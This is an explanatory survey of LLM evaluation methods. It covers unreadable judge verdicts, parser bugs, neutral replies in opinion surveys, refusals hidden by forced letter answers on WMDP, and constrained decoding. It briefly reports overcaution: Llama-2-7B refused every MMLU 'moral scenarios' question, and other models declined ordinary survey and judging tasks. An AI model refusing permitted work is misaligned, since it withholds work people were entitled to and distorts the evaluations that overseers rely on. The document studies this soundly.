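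| Count them as losses | 45/100 | 45.0% |

The candidate is ahead under the first two rules and behind under the third. Counting unreadable verdicts as losses resembles strict accuracy, but it can't be justified the same way, because it penalizes the candidate for the judge's failure to give a readable answer rather than for its own. The result also depends on which model the evaluator calls the candidate. If the two swapped roles, the other model would have a win rate of 31%, so each model would appear to lose to the other.

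Counting unreadable verdicts as ties treats both models alike, but it pulls the win rate towards 50%. If u is the share of unreadable verdicts and w is the win rate on the readable ones, the result is

50% + (1 − u) · (w − 50%)

In the example, this shrinks the candidate's margin over 50% from 9.2 points to 7.0. The rule can't change whether a candidate is ahead of the baseline, but it can change the order of two candidates. A candidate that wins 60% of its readable comparisons, with 24% of its verdicts unreadable, gets 57.6% and would rank below one that wins 58% with every verdict readable.

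The candidate is certain to be ahead only if its wins minus its losses exceed the number of unreadable verdicts. Here the lead is 14 and 24 verdicts are unreadable, so the candidate could be behind. Its true win rate could be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

### A judge that ran out of tokens

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), the parser failed on about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts and almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Both judges compared replies from two smaller Gemini models to 80 Arena-Hard prompts. Each judge saw every pair ten times in each order and ended its written comparison with A, B or "tie".

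The failed outputs reached the cap of 4,096 tokens before the verdict. Such a comparison normally takes a few hundred tokens, so Ayyagari attributes the long outputs to a fault in which the model repeats itself until it is cut off. The study had limited Gemini's internal reasoning to 128 tokens, the minimum allowed. This limit probably caused the fault, so the 24% applies to this set-up and not to Gemini 2.5 Pro in general.

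Ayyagari dropped the unreadable verdicts and found no identifiable kind of prompt where they were concentrated, but they must have been spread unevenly. Most prompts kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, so the rest must have lost at least 38% of theirs on average for the overall failure rate to reach 24%. One prompt produced no readable verdict in ten attempts with the replies in one order, so asking again would not have helped. Dropping the failures therefore gave some prompts much less weight than others.

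For the main experiment, Ayyagari made the judges return a structured object with an explanation followed by a verdict, which could only be A, B or "tie". At least 99.8% of the verdicts were then valid for every judge and benchmark. The new format apparently made the judges less likely to repeat themselves, as well as making their verdicts easier to read, because a judge that repeated itself inside the explanation would still have hit the cap.

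Another way to avoid truncation is to ask for the label alone, but this can change the verdict. In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 compared fixed replies from GPT-4.1 mini, the candidate, and o3-mini, the baseline. When the judge gave only a label, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the candidate's score fell from 53.5 to 49.4, where 50 means equal. The shorter prompt also left out the instructions for the judge to write its own answer first and correct mistakes, so the missing explanation may not account for the whole change.

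### Unreadable verdicts and changed verdicts

Judges can also change their minds when nothing in the set-up has changed. Ayyagari measured this with ten candidates, whose stored replies each judge compared with a baseline's ten times. The judges ran at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token and should in principle give the same output every time. The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison (in %):

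| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57 | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94 | 5.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16 | 9.71 |

Most comparisons got the same verdict in every run. On Arena-Hard, Gemini's verdict changed at least once on 12.5% of comparisons. For those comparisons, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

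In the earlier test with 80 prompts, Gemini's flip rate was 6.2% with the replies in one order and 7.6% in the other. These figures cover only readable verdicts, so a change from "A" to an unreadable output did not count as a flip. A judge can therefore look fairly stable while giving no verdict on almost a quarter of its calls.

Flips also change a win rate less than one would expect from their number, because they go in both directions and largely cancel. With Gemini as the judge, no candidate switched between beating the baseline and losing to it in any of the ten runs. Yorke ran one set-up three times, and on average 21.2% of the outcomes differed between two runs, but the overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. By contrast, a rule for unreadable verdicts treats all of them the same way, so its effects add up. In the example with 100 comparisons, counting the 24 unreadable verdicts as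 losses instead of ties lowers the win rate by 12 points.

Flipped verdicts matter more when two models are almost equal. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B had 39.3%. With Gemini as the judge, their order reversed in four of ten runs. Parsing failures could also reverse it. If 1% of Maverick's verdicts had become unreadable and counted as losses, its win rate would have fallen to about 39.2%, just below that of Llama 3.3 70B.

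### When INCORRECT counted as CORRECT

An extractor can also misread many verdicts even when it finds one in every output. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied how often small models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Searching the reply for the correct answer misses many such cases. For example, "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains "Mars", the correct answer that the model has just abandoned. They therefore used a judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to grade each reply as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR.

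The first graded run, on replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced these totals:

| CORRECT | INCORRECT | RETRACTED | UNCLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

According to the parsed verdicts, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had answered every general-knowledge question correctly before the user objected. Aamir and Bin Adil knew this was false because they had read replies in which the model settled on a wrong answer. The parser first checked whether the verdict contained the string "CORRECT". "INCORRECT" contains that string, so the parser recorded every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT".

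They changed the parser to match whole words and to look for INCORRECT first. They had stored the replies, so they only had to regrade them, which took minutes. In the full experiment, Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases. The faulty parser would have reported 0%, because it could never record an answer as wrong.

Like other false finds, the bug did not lower the parse rate. Aamir and Bin Adil recommend checking the distribution of verdicts for impossible values before trusting any label. This check works well when an entire category disappears, but a bug that misreads only a few verdicts can leave a believable distribution. For example, a parser that matches whole words would still read "not correct" as CORRECT. To find such errors, evaluators have to compare a sample of the judge's outputs with the labels the parser assigned.

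### How recent studies handle missing verdicts

*JudgeSense* tests whether judges give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. It classifies each output as a verdict if the parser can read it, as a refusal if the model's provider has flagged it as declined, and as malformed if the reply is complete but has no readable verdict. Providers use different codes for refusals, so software that checks for only one provider's code would count other providers' refusals as malformed.

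*JudgeSense* excludes refusals from the comparison because the judge gave no judgment, but counts malformed outputs as disagreement. This can make a judge look less consistent than it is. When Gemma 4 31B judged which of two passages was more relevant to a query, it repeated its verdict 90.4% of the time under identical instructions. But 9.2% of its outputs on this task were malformed, so format failures may explain most of the apparent inconsistency. Two judges with similar consistency could swap positions in a ranking only because one breaks the format more often.

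Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both problems on the same task, which used medical texts. Its 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed outputs. Among the calls it did not refuse, 32.7% were malformed under one wording and 12.2% under the other. Rewording seemed to reduce the model's consistency by 15.8 points, but *JudgeSense* does not treat this as evidence that the model's judgments depend on wording, because much of the difference could come from parsing. The model's agreement between wordings could be from 48.6% to 74.6%, depending on what the refused calls would have returned.

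*LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests in the Lao language, uses a judge model to compare each candidate's answers with GPT-5's on 500 open-ended prompts, in both orders. If the judge's output is invalid, *LaoBench* asks it once more and records a tie if the second output is also invalid. A candidate that wins in one order and gets no valid verdict in the other therefore scores 0.75 for that prompt.

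The tie rule has little effect on these scores because they are already close to 50%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the candidates' win rates ranged from 44.6% to 54.2%. For a candidate at 45%, turning a tenth of its verdicts into ties would add only half a point. That could still reverse the order of neighbouring models, such as Qwen3-Plus with reasoning (47.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 without it (48.0%), but each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the benchmark can't separate them. The choice of judge mattered far more. Qwen3-Max had a win rate of 45.2% when Gemini judged it and 52.8% when it judged itself.

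Yorke treats an unreadable verdict as missing and never fills it in. A prompt needs a readable verdict in both orders, and if either is unreadable, Yorke drops the prompt from every comparison that involves that set-up. Both sides of a comparison therefore cover the same prompts, so failures under one set of instructions can't leave it with easier or harder prompts than another. Dropping prompts doesn't pull scores towards 50%, but it can bias them if the lost prompts favour one model.

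It also discards readable verdicts. If 24% of calls failed at random, 0.76², or about 58%, of the prompts would have both verdicts. The loss grows when a study compares many runs on the same prompts. Yorke's main experiment had 17 runs in two orders, so a random failure rate of 1% would have left about 71% of the prompts. In fact, only 4 of the 17,000 outputs had no readable verdict, and 496 of the 500 prompts remained.

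In an earlier round, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 18 of the 24 unreadable verdicts. Eight of its outputs reached a cap of 16,000 tokens, four ended in very long runs of blank space, and six were of normal length but gave no label. Yorke checked the 15 prompts lost to these failures and found that they did not differ from the rest in the relative length or formatting of the two replies. An evaluator who drops unreadable verdicts can make the same check and also see whether another judge's verdicts on the lost prompts favour one model.

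## Surveys of models' opinions and preferences

Researchers also give language models opinion polls, political questionnaires and moral dilemmas. These have no answer key, so an evaluator can't count an unreadable reply as wrong. Replying "it depends" to an arithmetic question is a failure to answer, but the same reply to a question about gun control may accurately show how the model treats the subject. An extractor that drops that reply or converts it to "agree" changes the finding.

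Suppose a model reads 100 political statements. It agrees with 25, disagrees with 15 and gives a neutral reply to 60.

| Treatment of the neutral replies | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 62.5% agreement (25/40) |
| Count each as half an agreement | 55% agreement |
| Report them separately | 25% agree, 15% disagree, 60% neutral |
| Ask again and insist on a choice | 25% to 85% agreement |

The first row describes a model that usually agrees, and the third row describes one that usually takes no side. The range in the last row is calculated the same way as the bounds for missing answers on an ordinary test.

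### First letters and written answers

Probability scoring always returns one of the listed options, so it can't record a refusal unless refusal is one of them. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how far the results of probability scoring differ from what models write. They gave six chat models 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, with "Refused" among the options. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and compared the most probable first letter with the choice in the written reply.

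The first letter and the written answer differed 66.2% of the time with Llama-2-7B and 13.3% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model also had the highest refusal rate, 51.4%, while the larger one refused less than 10% of the time. Refusals caused much of the mismatch, but many written answers that weren't refusals also differed from the first letter. These models date from 2023, so the rates describe that generation of chat models, not current ones.

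One of the prompts showed the required format with a made-up question that ended "Answer: C". With this prompt, the first-letter method recorded C as the 70-billion-parameter model's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt had only an instruction to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly, so a researcher who looked only at the first letters would have mistaken the effect of the formatting example for the model's opinions.

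On a hand-labelled sample of the written replies, string matching correctly identified the chosen option in only 55% of cases. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 1,000 labelled replies did so in 99%, and fine-tuning on just 80 gave 96%.

Wang and colleagues also found refusals on MMLU, which does have an answer key. Llama-2-7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject. It failed that subject completely when they scored its written replies, but not when they scored its letter probabilities.

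### Forced answers to the Political Compass test

The Political Compass test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". The respondent chooses from four options between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option.

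Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the statements and options without insisting on a choice. A version of Mistral 7B gave valid answers most often, to 75.8% of the statements. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and the fourth, a version of GPT-3.5, gave one.

They then read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. But 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 were refusals to answer. A parser that labels all of these "invalid" does not distinguish between a balanced essay, a one-sided one and a refusal.

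Röttger and colleagues pressed models to choose an answer with four increasingly forceful prompts, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. With these prompts, the two GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the statements, while the two GPT-4 models still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but largely stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned harmful consequences. A survey that forces a choice can therefore still have many missing answers, and how many depends on the model and the prompt.

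Even a valid forced answer may not match what the model writes when it has more room. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write a blog post or similar text taking a clear stance on each statement. In these texts, GPT-3.5 usually disagreed with 19 statements that it had usually agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so at least one of the two formats must have shifted the answers in a consistent direction. GPT-4 sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and its labels matched human ones for at least 99% of a sample from each model, so misreading can't explain the changes.

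The results depended on the wording of the question as well as on parsing. Small changes, such as asking for the model's "perspective" or how it "perceives" a statement, could move a model further on the political compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed options miss much of what a model might write, but defends them as a consistent and practical way to compare models on a large scale. It limits its conclusions to positions on this test, which is close to Röttger and colleagues' recommendation to make claims about a specific setting rather than a model's values in general. The defence is weaker when models differ in how often they answer, because the models are then compared on different statements.

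### Whether a forced choice reveals a preference

The same question arises in a dispute about how models value human lives. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 10 lives in the United States or 10 in Nigeria, with no neutral option. They inferred from many such choices how much a model values each outcome, and argued that models develop coherent value systems as they get larger. GPT-4o appeared to value lives in Pakistan more than lives in China, and lives in China more than lives in the United States.

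Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this ranking depended on the missing neutral option. They had GPT-4o compare every pair among 11 countries, in both orders and three times over. A four-point scale required the model to favour one country at least slightly, while a five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o ranked the countries unequally on the four-point scale, as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all the countries had the same score.

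Khan and colleagues conclude that such outputs depend largely on how the question is put, and that the forced ranking is poor evidence of a "deeply ingrained" bias. Their result shows that GPT-4o does not express unequal valuations when it can decline to, but it does not show that the forced choices were arbitrary. Random choices would have given the countries nearly equal scores on average, but the forced scale produced a ranking. Training may have taught the model to call all lives equal when that reply is available, while a slight but systematic leaning remains when it is not. Forcing a choice may instead create the leaning, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices between different numbers of lives, so it tests their general finding and not their exact exchange rates.

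Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) discuss good reasons to force a choice in *Mind the Gap*, a different paper from the study of spaces before answer letters with the same title. Most models endorse both honesty and helpfulness, so a researcher can learn which they prioritize only by making the two conflict. A system that has to act may also have no neutral option. The objection is that a choice between two options makes the answer very sensitive to framing.

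When a model has no preference, something other than preference, such as the position of the options, has to settle a forced choice. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two legitimate actions in 225 scenarios, and scored each model by the share of its choices that fell on the secular or "emancipative" side. The options always appeared in the same order, and that side was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could tell the sides apart. A model that takes the second option whenever it is undecided would therefore look more secular and emancipative than it is. A pilot found no substantial order effect, but Didenko and colleagues no longer have the details needed to judge how small an effect it could have detected. They plan to repeat part of the test in both orders.

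Earlier studies disagree about which way closed options distort results. Didenko and colleagues cite one that found models' choices became closer to random after correction for the order and labels of the options, which suggests that the apparent opinions were partly artefacts. Another found that cultural differences became stronger when models could answer freely, and a third found fairly consistent answers in the two formats. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to run both formats on the same questions.

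### Rankings built from the remaining answers

Mahajan and colleagues measured the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models over 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. For stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values should take priority. For revealed preferences, they had it choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas and credited each choice to the values that supported the chosen action. They ran both surveys once with a forced choice and once with two more options, "equal" and "depends".

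With the extra options, between 48.2% and 100% of a model's stated preferences were neutral. Mahajan and colleagues left these replies out and ranked the values from the rest. They then measured how well each model's stated ranking matched its revealed one, and whether the match was closer for more capable models:

| Neutral replies allowed | Match between the two rankings | Rank correlation between match and capability (16 models) |
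|---|---|---|
| In neither survey | Varied widely | −0.20 |
| In the stated survey only | Much closer in general | 0.58 |
| In both surveys | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Llama 3.1 405B's match (1 means identical rankings) rose from about 0.2 in the first row to about 0.7 in the second. Only the correlation of 0.58 is statistically significant. Of the three methods, only the second could lead a researcher to report that more capable models act more consistently with their stated values.

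Mahajan and colleagues argue that the match is closer because neutral replies filter out weak preferences. That seems plausible, but the match then describes only the comparisons on which a model took a side. Each model had 1,200 stated comparisons (240 ordered pairs of values in five wordings), and at a neutral rate of 48.2%, about 620 of them remain. The researchers excluded a model from this analysis only if its neutral rate was above 99%. At exactly 99%, 12 comparisons would remain, too few to link 16 values in a single ranking.

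The low match in the last row has a similar cause. Some models, including versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, gave neutral replies to nearly all the dilemmas, so their revealed rankings came from the small share of replies left after the neutral ones were discarded. The low match does not show that these models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future studies include neutral replies in the analysis.

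### Hazardous questions that lose their refusals

A fixed answer format can also hide refusals on tests with an answer key. WMDP is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave it to two 8-billion-parameter models, once with the answer options and once as open questions.

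For the multiple-choice version, they told the model to output only a letter and counted a refusal if its most probable next token was not A, B, C or D. For the open version, they removed the options, reworded questions that depended on them, and generated eight or ten replies to each question. They searched these replies for phrases such as "I cannot".

Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer in 3,713 of 36,680 open-ended replies, or about 10%. It almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions it had refused at least six times out of ten in open-ended form. It answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused. Its multiple-choice score therefore reflects whether it can identify the correct answer, not whether it would give that answer to a user who asked.

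The evidence from Qwen3-8B is weaker. The model also almost never refused a multiple-choice question, but it refused in only 375 of 29,344 open replies (1.3%), so there were few refusals for the multiple-choice format to remove. Epifantsev and colleagues tested no larger models. They also detected refusals differently in the two formats, and a single token can't show a refusal that would have come later in the reply.

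A developer testing whether a model has dangerous knowledge may prefer the multiple-choice version, since a refusal would hide that knowledge. But the multiple-choice score is poor evidence about the model's safeguards. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend adding open questions to assess those.

### Turning moral judgements into numbers

Studies of moral judgement usually let models write a reply and then match it to one of two options. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each. Their program first looked for the exact answer requested, then for common variations of it, and finally for matching word stems, ignoring differences in endings.

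Some models had declined to choose in early trials, so the final prompts told them not to begin with "I cannot" or "As an AI language model". Small models sometimes copied "I cannot" from this instruction and continued with unrelated text. Scherrer and colleagues did not count these replies to the clear-cut scenarios as refusals, but a program that searched for the phrase would have counted them.

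They left invalid answers out of their calculations. If a model gave no valid answer to any repetition of a question, they recorded a probability of 0.5 for each action. A model that always refused would then look as uncertain as possible about the dilemma, just like one that chose each action half the time. Invalid answers made up about 1% or less of the total for most models, so the rule probably had little effect in this study. It could have a large effect on the results for a model that refuses as often as Llama-2-7B did on the Pew questions.

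Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to judge a person who had either helped or not helped someone else. The prompt required the answer "good" or "bad". The parser read only the first paragraph with any content:

| Text in the first paragraph | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| "good" without "bad" | 1 |
| "bad" without "good" | 0 |
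| "neutral" | 0.5 |
| Anything else | Invalid, left out of the average |

Three models had high rates of invalid replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, while Llama 2 13B usually did judge but added an explanation that contained both "good" and "bad". In one example, it gave its opinion of a man who had refused to help as "bad", then mentioned the qualities of "a good person", so the parser discarded the reply even though the verdict was clear. The rules also count "neutral" as 0.5 but exclude "I cannot provide a judgment" from the average, although neither reply chooses a side.

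The missing judgements were not a random sample, because Claude and Phi-4 declined more often when the person had not helped or when the prompt did not spell out the costs and benefits of helping. Models disagreed most about people who refused to help someone with a bad reputation, so some of the missing answers were in the cases that mattered most to the comparison. Pires and colleagues publish each model's rate of invalid replies for different kinds of prompt, so readers can see where this could affect the results.

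A low overall rate of missing replies can still hide such gaps. In the study by Didenko and colleagues, only 2,658 of 148,500 English replies (1.79%) were refusals or unreadable. Just 51 were explicit refusals, and most of the others were blank or unreadable text. But four models gave no usable answer to some scenarios in any of 30 attempts. These 38 combinations of model and scenario account for 1,140 of the missing replies, or 43%. Didenko and colleagues excluded missing replies from their main analysis and ran another in which they filled each gap with the most common answer to that scenario. This tests whether the gaps affect the ranking, but it also assigns a model a choice it never made, so a survey should still list the scenarios each model left unanswered.

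## Constrained decoding as an alternative to parsing

Evaluators can use constrained decoding instead of extracting answers from finished text. As the model writes, the software running it blocks every token that would break a required format. On a four-option question, for example, it can permit only A, B, C or D where the answer should be. OpenAI and other providers offer this technique under names such as "structured outputs". It prevents most unreadable replies, but researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether it also makes models less accurate.

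### How a mask changes the probabilities

The evaluator first describes the permitted replies with a regular expression, a grammar (a set of rules for building valid text) or a JSON schema (a list of the fields an object must have and the type of value in each). Before each new token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted reply. It masks all the others by setting their probability to zero, then renormalises the rest by scaling up their probabilities until they add up to 1.

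Let h be everything in the prompt and the reply so far, P(s | h) the model's probability for token s, and V(h) the set of permitted tokens. The new probability is

P_C(s | h) = P(s | h) / Z(h) if s is in V(h), and 0 otherwise

where Z(h) is the total probability of the permitted tokens. If Z(h) is 0.4, the model would have written a forbidden token 60% of the time, and the software multiplies the probability of each permitted token by 2.5.

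If the mask allows only an option letter at the start of the reply, and the software always picks the most probable token, constrained decoding gives the same answer as comparing the letters' probabilities at that position. Both methods are unreliable if the model would otherwise have begun with other words.

### When a constraint cannot do harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a constraint can't lower the probability of the correct answer if it permits that answer. Suppose the correct answer consists of T tokens and follows a fixed prompt and fixed reasoning. Without a mask, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The mask divides each of these by the value of Z at that step, so

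P_C(answer) = P(answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Every Z is above 0 and at most 1, so the result is at least P(answer). It is higher if the mask removes a token with nonzero probability at any step along the correct answer.

The proof compares runs with the same prompt and reasoning, so it doesn't cover the prompt changes that usually accompany a constraint. It also assumes that only one exact string counts as correct, with or without the mask.

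An example shows why that last assumption matters. Suppose the key is 89000 and the model has already written "89". A constraint that permits only digits blocks the most likely next token:

| Next token | Resulting answer | Model's probability | Probability with commas blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ",000" | 89,000 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "000" | 89000 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| "0000" | 890000 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

A strict parser that accepts only "89000" would mark the unconstrained answer correct with probability 0.30. Constrained decoding raises this to 0.75, as the proof predicts, but a parser that ignores commas would reach 0.90 with no constraint. Masking does worse than this parser because it forbids the string "89,000", even though that is another way to write the right number. The 0.6 probability of "89,000" is redistributed in proportion to the remaining probabilities, so 0.45 goes to "89000" and 0.15 goes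 to "890000", which is ten times the correct value.

These figures assume that the software samples tokens at random. If it always takes the most probable token, the model writes 89,000 without the mask and 89000 with it, and the lenient parser accepts both. The mask would still cause an error if "0000" were more likely than "000". An evaluator can avoid the problem by allowing commas and removing them afterwards.

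The inequality holds for each permitted string, so it also holds for any set of them, such as all valid JSON replies with the right answer. If the prompt stays the same and the scorer accepts only replies that the mask permits, masking can't lower expected strict accuracy. When a study finds that it does, either the scorer accepted replies that the mask forbids, or something besides the mask changed.

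### Where the constraint starts

An evaluator can constrain the whole reply, only the answer, or a separate extraction step. For a problem whose answer is 18, the model or models would write:

| Constrained part | Text produced |
|---|---|
| Whole reply | A JSON object with the working in a "reason" field and 18 in an "answer" field |
| Answer after free reasoning | Ordinary text, then a JSON object with only the answer |
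| Second call | Ordinary text, which a model then converts into a JSON object |

When the constraint covers the whole reply, the model has to reason inside a JSON string. It can't reason in ordinary text first, even if that would improve its answer.

*Thinking before constraining*, an earlier paper by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), describes a method that lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then switches on the mask. In the group's later tests, the trigger is the token that would normally end the reply, so when the model finishes its reasoning, the software makes it add an answer in the required form instead of stopping.

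A second call works like Answer Regeneration with a mask added, so here too the second model may answer the question itself.

Nguyen and colleagues compared all three methods on a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names. The scores with a mask (in %) show that placement can decide whether a small model succeeds at all:

| Model | Whole reply | Answer after free reasoning | Second call |
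|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6 | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens when the mask covered the whole reply and 157 when it could reason freely first, so it probably wrote out much less of its reasoning in JSON. The larger Qwen models did almost as well or slightly better in JSON than when they could reason freely first.

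### The dispute in 2024 and 2025

*Let Me Speak Freely?* started the argument in 2024 by reporting that format restrictions make models reason worse. One of its tests gave GPT-4o mini three reasoning tasks with different degrees of restriction. JSON mode is a setting that guarantees valid JSON but not particular fields, while an enforced schema fixes the fields too. The average scores (in %) were:

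| Task | Free text | Format requested | JSON mode | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.57 | 87.17 | 86.95 | 91.71 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.85 | 81.46 | 76.43 | 81.77 |
| Joining last letters | 83.11 | 84.73 | 76.00 | 86.07 |

On GSM8K, requesting a format without masking invalid tokens lowered the score by more than 7 points, and enforcing a schema recovered more than half of that loss. The scores also varied by several points between prompt wordings, so the smaller differences mean little.

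JSON mode did worst on all three tasks. *Let Me Speak Freely?* traces one of the worst JSON-mode results, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the last-letter task, to the order of the fields. In every JSON-mode reply, the model wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it had to answer before doing any reasoning. A schema that puts the reasoning first would have prevented this.

Some of the other losses may come from replies that could not be parsed. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.99% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON in general and 23.44% when it specified the fields. The paper reports that 60.07% of this model's JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse, which could account for most of the drop. But only 0.15% of Llama 3 8B's JSON replies on the last-letter task failed to parse, and its score was still 38 points lower than with free text.

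On classification tasks, restricting the output often helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, possibly because the restriction ruled out answers that were not on the list.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the paper's conclusion on behalf of dottxt, which develops constrained decoding software. Nguyen and colleagues cite this reply for the argument that the comparison between the constrained and unconstrained tests was unfair. The reversed fields support that objection, since a model that has to answer before reasoning has a harder task.

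Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) then reported in *JSONSchemaBench* that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4%, even on GSM8K. They published the benchmark through the Guidance project, whose constrained decoding software performed best on it. Both replies therefore came from groups with an interest in the technique, which made independent tests more valuable.

### Requesting a format and enforcing it

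*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of the prompt from that of the mask. It tests six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems, with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as the output formats. It compares a prompt that requests a format without a mask, the same prompt with a mask, and a prompt that requests no format.

Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect was already present without the mask, and only three showed a loss from masking alone.

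Some losses were larger than the averages. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points when it had to answer in JSON and 15.6 when the software also enforced the format. When an output didn't parse, Lee and colleagues used regular expressions to search it for the answer. Unmasked runs could therefore get credit for correct answers in invalid JSON, so masking could lower accuracy here without contradicting the proof.

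They also found that their scoring initially exaggerated the effect. A symbolic checker missed correct mathematical answers inside the different kinds of markup, so they used a language model to compare the answers instead, which reduced the measured loss. Researchers studying format restrictions can easily mistake an extraction failure for worse reasoning.

Three of the four commercial models tested scored higher on average when asked for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 each. Requesting a format may therefore do little harm to the scores of most current commercial models. The effects of masking were less predictable. When the software enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano's score on the mathematics problems fell by 59.4 points.

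*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also found that the prompt had a large effect on MATH-Hard results. GPT-4o-mini lost 26 points when the prompt contained heavy JSON instructions, but only 9 points with JSON mode, a drop that was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, it lost 28 points with either JSON or XML, so the loss was not caused by JSON's syntax. When the software forced the model to answer through a function call, its typical reply had 328 tokens, compared with 752 for ordinary reasoning.

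### Valid objects with wrong answers

Very small models can lose more. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on short generated problems. One prompt requested JSON. In the other condition, the software enforced a schema for the answer alone, which left no field for reasoning:

| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that fit the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
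| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Usable output with the right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |

The enforced schema appears to lower scores by nearly 9 points if the scorer accepts right answers in broken JSON, but by only 1 point if it doesn't. One model, SmolLM2-1.7B, scored higher with the enforced schema, which Ray attributes to the model's weak results when JSON was requested only in the prompt.

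Ray also had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt requested JSON, 91.5% of the entries were correct, compared with only 48.0% when the software enforced the schema, though every output was valid in both conditions. Of the 104 incorrect entries with the enforced schema, 102 were wrong only in their duration. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

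Masking alone doesn't seem to explain this result. All the unmasked entries already fitted the schema, so a mask that allowed everything that fits the schema would have had almost nothing to block. The software may have enforced something narrower, such as a fixed order of fields or particular spacing, or another setting may have differed.

Verma tested schema enforcement on function calls, in which a model has to choose a function and its arguments, and got the expected results. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema didn't change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

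### Where Verma and Nguyen disagree

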